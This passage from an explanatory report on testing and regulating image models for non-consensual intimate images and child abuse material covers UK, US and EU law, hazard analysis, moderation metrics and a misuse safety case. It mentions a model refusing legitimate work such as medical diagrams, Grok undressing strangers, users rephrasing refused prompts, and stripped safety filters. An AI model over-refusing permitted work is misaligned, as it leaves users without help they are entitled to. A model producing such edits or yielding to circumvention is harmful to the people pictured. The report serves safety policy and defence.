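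They ask companies to promise a safe harbour, a commitment not to sue over research done in good faith. The protection would depend on how a researcher behaved, not on whether the company had approved her beforehand, because a company could otherwise approve friendly testers and leave its critics open to lawsuits. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to support such research with bounties and a channel for reporting flaws.

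In 2022, the US Justice Department gave security researchers similar protection by adopting a policy against charging good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. A company's promise is weaker because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, it can protect researchers from the company's civil claims but has no effect on criminal law.

### When permission isn't enough

A bank can let a red team break in because the law against break-ins protects the bank. The law against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) protects children, so an image model's owner can't authorise anyone to generate CSAM with it, and therefore can't lawfully run the most direct test of its safeguards.

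Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, describe what different groups in the United States may legally do with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI developers generally may not possess, generate or train on it. The hotlines that receive reports may store it and train detectors on it, but they may not test whether a model can produce it. Law enforcement may do all of these things but can lack the money or expertise. By contrast, developers testing defences against malware may lawfully write malicious programs and train on them.

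Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, suggests assuming that a model able to draw both children and nude adults can combine the two. Kale and colleagues tested the general idea with harmless traits. They trained image models on pictures of blond people without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blond. The models could then draw blond people wearing glasses, but only once they had enough training data.

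Such experiments show that removing the illegal pictures from the training data may not be enough. They can't establish how often a company's own model would produce CSAM, or whether its filters would stop the requests offenders actually make. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises testers to imitate real misuse while staying within the law, but testers often can't do both for this kind of content.

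### Britain's new defence

In November 2025 the British government proposed widening the range of model tests that ministers could authorise. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that existing law blocked companies from testing whether a model could make this material, or exposed them to serious legal risk. An earlier draft of the bill already allowed ministers to authorise some tests for CSAM. The amendments added non-consensual intimate images, extreme pornography and some other kinds of child abuse content, such as advice on grooming.

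The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* describes how the defence would work. Once Parliament has approved detailed regulations, the Secretary of State can authorise particular testers, who may include officials, and can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. Testers who break the conditions could face a fine. A minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

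The bill became law as the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April 2026. The Act lets the Secretary of State permit testing, according to the UK Government's factsheet. A company has no protection until regulations are in force and it has its own authorisation. The law firm DWF reported that only certain parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. In August the official text still listed a related offence, possessing a model made or adapted to generate CSAM, as not yet in force. The testing defence is meant to cover that offence too, since a tester may need to keep such a model to examine it.

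Requiring authorisation in advance is much stricter than the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want for ordinary research. Authorisation depends on who the tester is, and an independent critic may find it hard to get. The stricter approach is easier to defend for this material, because an offender could otherwise claim to have been testing a model. But it could leave Britain with only a few approved testers, most of them working for the companies whose models they test.

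### The American position

When Mithani (2025) reviewed the law in September 2025 in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the United States had no federal protection for testing whether models can produce such material. Arkansas had made an exception for adversarial testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for a state-level good-faith safe harbour, which would have the same limit.

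Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that a narrow federal law would help most. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers, but a later administration could withdraw it. To keep out offenders posing as researchers, Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's own employees and contractors, which would exclude independent testers.

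Some of the resistance to protecting testers is political. Pfefferkorn has heard people object that it would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. The bill addresses abuse material in training data, which is a different problem from generating pictures to test a finished model.

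Legal uncertainty slows down even specialists. A Thorn engineer told Mithani that Thorn would do more of its own testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to handle the images.

A change in the law would help developers who want to test their models and are afraid to, but it wouldn't make a reluctant company test its own. Pixel Envy agrees with Pfefferkorn that testers need protection but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. In January, anyone could have asked Grok to alter a consenting adult's photograph, without needing a special legal defence, and discovered that it would undress strangers.

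## Would safety engineering or content moderation fit better?

Safety engineers begin by asking what an image editor might do to the people in the photographs. A company that asks this before launch can find out that its editor undresses strangers, without having to imagine an attacker. Content moderators, who decide what people may post on a platform, begin with the pictures already in circulation and the complaints about them. Developers could use either approach instead of security thinking, or to fill its gaps.

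### Which way the harm travels

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. A bank's login page provides security by protecting the bank's records from thieves. When an image model makes a nude picture of a stranger, the system harms someone outside it. Khlaaf therefore thinks threat modelling is the wrong main tool for such harms. A safety assessment can still include a threat model, because a threat is one kind of hazard.

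A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Engineers rate the risk of each hazard by combining its *severity*, or how bad the harm would be, with its *likelihood*. Khlaaf uses a table based on an American military standard, with four levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of frequency, from improbable to frequent. A team rates its hazards, adds measures against the worst ones and rates them again, until it can accept the remaining risk.

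The method also covers systems that do exactly what their designers wanted. In Khlaaf's example, designers require a self-driving car to move into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if that would make other drivers brake or swerve sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and break the second. An image editor can likewise follow every instruction, including one to undress somebody. A matching safety requirement would forbid edits that show more of a person's body than the original photograph did.

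McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. With autonomous vehicles, they had to check that assumption.

### Safe for what use?

Khlaaf also borrows the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so engineers specify the roads and weather before they assess it.

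A general-purpose model has no such domain. People use the same chatbot for medical questions, legal letters and fiction, and each use has its own hazards, so nobody can list every hazard. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each intended use.

McDermid and his co-authors make the same point with a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail residents, while in a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. One of the three authors advised on an electric motor that car makers could install in several layouts. Analysing the motor for every possible layout was harder than analysing one actual car.

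This is a strong argument against judging a model apart from its setting, which Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against. It is a weaker excuse for a company that sells a product. X's button for altering other people's photographs with Grok had a fairly clear domain: pictures of real people, untrained users and publicly visible results. X could have assessed the button even though nobody could assess everything the model behind it might do. But a domain describes only the uses that designers expect, and people who misuse a product have no reason to keep to those uses.

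### One photograph, two analyses

The table works through one hazard for an invented editor of this kind.

| Part of the assessment | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Photographs of real people, often posted by someone other than the user |
| Hazard | The editor makes a realistic nude of an identifiable person who has not agreed |
| Possible triggers | A request to undress her; a request for beach clothes that the model takes too far |
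| Person harmed | The woman in the photograph, who may have no account |
| Severity | Critical, the second-highest level |
| Frequency without safeguards | Frequent |
| Safeguards | Block edits that expose more of the body; check each result before release; let the person pictured report it |
| Frequency with safeguards | Unknown until somebody measures it |

Both the severity and the frequency ratings require judgment. In Khlaaf's table, injury to a few people is "major", one level below "critical", and death is "catastrophic". Euronews (2026) cites research that found higher odds of suicide plans, suicide attempts and self-harm among people threatened with the release of sexual pictures. A cautious team could therefore justify any of the top three levels. The frequency rating depends on whether the team counts per user or across the whole service. If one edit in 1,000 wrongly produces a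 sexual picture, the hazard looks rare to a single user, but a service that handles a million edits a month will produce about 1,000 such pictures.

A threat model for the same editor would start with a user who wants a nude and list what he can see and change. It would miss the beach clothes, because that case had no attacker. It would probably also miss problems inside the company, such as the safety team finishing its rules for the filter a week after the button goes live, or the filter's records never reaching the engineers who adjust the model. A hazard analysis can find both, because some versions examine how people and teams control a system as well as how its parts work.

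Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, found problems of this kind when they applied two safety methods to text-to-image systems that artists use. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. Each analysis of a single stage, such as preparing the training data, took 10 to 12 hours. They identified more than 50 possible hazards and failures without knowing the details of any model. One, already known to researchers, was that poor filtering of training data could lead to non-consensual sexual images. Another was that safety requirements might reach the product team too late, a problem outsiders rarely discuss because companies keep such matters private.

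The study by Rismani and colleagues was a demonstration, and nobody checked whether the predicted failures happened. Khlaaf also rejects using one of their two methods, failure modes and effects analysis, on AI systems. The method lists the ways each step or part can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. Khlaaf objects that engineers developed it for hardware parts with measurable failure rates, whereas models fail because of how people designed and trained them. Rismani and colleagues partly avoided this objection by studying the steps around the model, because they found the model hard to divide into parts. But the scores can still mislead. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection scores 100, and so does one rated 2, 10 and 5, although the first might kill somebody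 and the second might only annoy them.

The threat model is better at describing what users do after the company adds its safeguards. One user may reword a refused request, and another may open a new account after a ban. A third may flood the report form with complaints to get innocent pictures removed, which is an attack on a safeguard recommended in the hazard analysis.

Attackers also make it harder to estimate how likely a failure is, because a published way past the filter can turn a rare failure into a common one. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate this likelihood, so including a threat model in a safety assessment doesn't by itself produce a reliable estimate.

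### What content moderators would add

Content moderation developed around material that people post, and its rules have always been contentious. Platforms publish these rules, revise them after complaints or news events, and write exceptions for art and medicine. A moderation team therefore expects the disputes about nudity that cause trouble for a security policy.

Moderators also have a useful measure called prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules:

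prevalence = views of forbidden content / all views.

Since 2018, Facebook has published estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that show forbidden content, based on samples that its staff label. If 30 of 100,000 sampled views show forbidden content, the prevalence is about 0.03%. A company that hosts an image model could sample the model's outputs every week. Unlike a test on a fixed list of attack prompts, the sample would include accidental forbidden outputs and plain requests for forbidden content in proportion to how often they happen.

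View counts are a better measure of harm for viral videos than for intimate pictures. A nude of a schoolgirl may do her great harm even if only one classmate sees it, so an image company should count pictures rather than views.

Appeals would help when a model refuses a legitimate request. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most platforms to let users contest the removal of their posts. A nurse usually has no such option when an image model refuses to make a medical diagram. If a company let users contest refusals and published how many it reversed, outsiders could see how often its filters blocked legitimate work.

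Moderation also gives the person in a picture a way to help stop it from spreading. StopNCII, a service that a British charity launched in 2021, lets adults turn intimate pictures into digital fingerprints on their own phones. They send only the fingerprints, which participating platforms use to block copies.

Fingerprints work badly against people who adapt. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It blocked about 1.2 million of them during upload, but roughly 300,000 got through. The company found more than 800 visibly different versions. Generated pictures make the problem worse, because the fingerprint of one nude won't match the next one the model makes.

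Moderators also usually act after a picture has been made. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* contrasts American and British regulators, who concentrate on removing posted material, with the EU, which targets the systems that generate it. America's Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate picture after a valid request, but a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon. If its maker keeps it on his own computer, no moderator will see it.

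### The case for combining them

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who adopt only one approach will neglect what the other covers. Its best precedent is medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the regulator had to issue separate guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. This is evidence against assuming that a safety assessment will include a good threat model just because it can. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

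Some people dismiss jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice that chatbots give is too poor to hurt anyone, and a safety engineer might agree that the present hazard is small. A security researcher can reply that somebody has defeated the safeguard, and that developers should learn to protect it before models become more capable. Treating the safeguard as the asset makes the threat model clearer and research easier, but a company still needs a safety assessment to decide whether the safeguard protects anybody.

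Designing for the average case can conflict with designing for the worst case. A hidden watermark, for example, can show viewers that a machine made a picture, but a determined person may be able to remove it. A team that considered only the worst case would reject the watermark and lose an easy way to inform viewers, while a team that considered only the average case might rely on it to catch forgers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also treats safety and security as separate disciplines, and recommends managing both under one framework, with red teams that look for accidents as well as attacks.

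Safety engineers can also help judge defence in depth. McDermid and his co-authors ask whether the idea of a *common mode failure*, in which several components fail in the same way at the same time, could be used to assess AI safeguards. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1%, but two filters that learned from the same data and share the same blind spots could still miss 10%.

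The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, its guidance from 2025, turns the combination into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which threat actors they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep people out and those that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence that they work, partly from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
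5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The first step needs a threat model. The last step resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument that engineers in fields such as aviation use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. None of the five steps deals with accidents or wrongful refusals, because the guidance is about misuse.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out such an argument for a hypothetical developer of a hosted assistant. A red team records how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. The developer then estimates how many people would be willing to spend that long.

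As an invented example, suppose a dangerous project takes a novice 20 weeks without AI, eight weeks with an unguarded assistant, and 18 weeks with a guarded one, because getting past the safeguards takes ten weeks. If 100 people would attempt the project at eight weeks, 12 at 18 weeks and ten at 20 weeks, the unguarded assistant adds 90 attempts and the guarded one adds two. The developer compares the added risk with a limit it set in advance. This comparison is more informative than an attack success rate because it connects the test to the number of people who might do harm.

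The estimate depends on experts' guesses about how long people would persist. The example also concerns large-scale harm by novices who work at it for more than two weeks, and it gives the developer a month to respond to a rising risk, a figure Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in. A month would be far too long for an image editor, since one request takes a minute and the flood of Grok pictures reached millions within days.

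### Reading the European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans certain systems that generate NCII or CSAM, and sets 2 December 2026 as the date from which the ban applies. A provider may not put a system on the market if making such material is its "intended purpose". For other systems, the ban applies only if two conditions are met. Forbidden output must be foreseeable and reproducible, and the system must lack adequate safeguards. With *I* for the intended purpose, *F* for foreseeable and reproducible output and *S* for adequate safeguards, the rule is

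banned if *I*, or if *F* and not *S*.

*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) presents missing safeguards as a separate ground for the ban, but the official text joins the two conditions with "and".

The regulation doesn't say which traditions its wording comes from. The table gives the closest match for each phrase.

| Words in the regulation | Closest tradition |
|---|---|
| "intended purpose" | Safety engineering, which asks whether a system is safe when it works as designed |
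| "reasonably foreseeable" outcome | Safety engineering, which lists hazards before anyone has suffered them |
| "reproducible outcome" | Security, where a finder shows that a flaw can be triggered again |
| "without requiring significant technical modification" | Security, as a limit on what the attacker can do |
| "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" | Safety engineering, which reduces risk as far as is practicable |
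| "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Safety engineering and threat modelling |
| "correct observed or reported misuse" | Moderation, for the reports, and security, for the patch |

Under the condition about foreseeable output, a provider can break the law even if no user tries to misuse its system, for example if an editor repeatedly returns nudes when people ask for beach clothes. However, the ban on use applies to a business or other user who deploys the system only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the recitals, which explain the law's aims, exclude accidents.

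The law also settles some arguments about nudity by defining the forbidden picture narrowly. A picture of an adult is banned only if it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish bodies or realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, including many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry over Grok. An edit may improve the contrast of an existing nude, but it may not "increase the exposure" of intimate parts. This rule is close to the safety requirement for the invented editor, except that the law allows the edit if the person pictured consents.

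The standard for safeguards is much less precise. They must "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, but the regulation gives no failure rate. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider needs evidence that its safeguards work, and a safeguard that is adequate this year may not be next year. It is also unclear how often a prompt must work for its output to count as "reproducible". Eight times in ten clearly qualifies. Once in 1,000 tries may not, though such a prompt would still produce many pictures on a busy service.

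A single successful jailbreak doesn't automatically put a provider in breach. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly reflects this, since it requires reasonable measures rather than perfect ones. But the European rule also requires a provider to consider foreseeable ways around its safeguards and respond when people find new ones. Qi and colleagues had suggested that in the United States, by contrast, users who bypass good safeguards might break the legal link between the company and the harm.

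Moderation plays a smaller part. The recitals mention "notice and action mechanisms", through which people report material and the provider responds, only as one of several measures a provider could use. The new provisions give artists no right of appeal when a provider refuses a lawful request out of caution. For CSAM, the recitals accept red teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence, so what testers may do still depends on the country.

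The duty to correct misuse is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Under the recitals, corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A provider can publish a safer version, but it can't change the copies people already have. It is also unclear which changes by a user count as "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of pictures probably counts. Leaving out a separate safety filter takes very little skill, and anyone could do it with the first public version of Stable Diffusion. Regulators will have to decide whether a provider should have planned for that.
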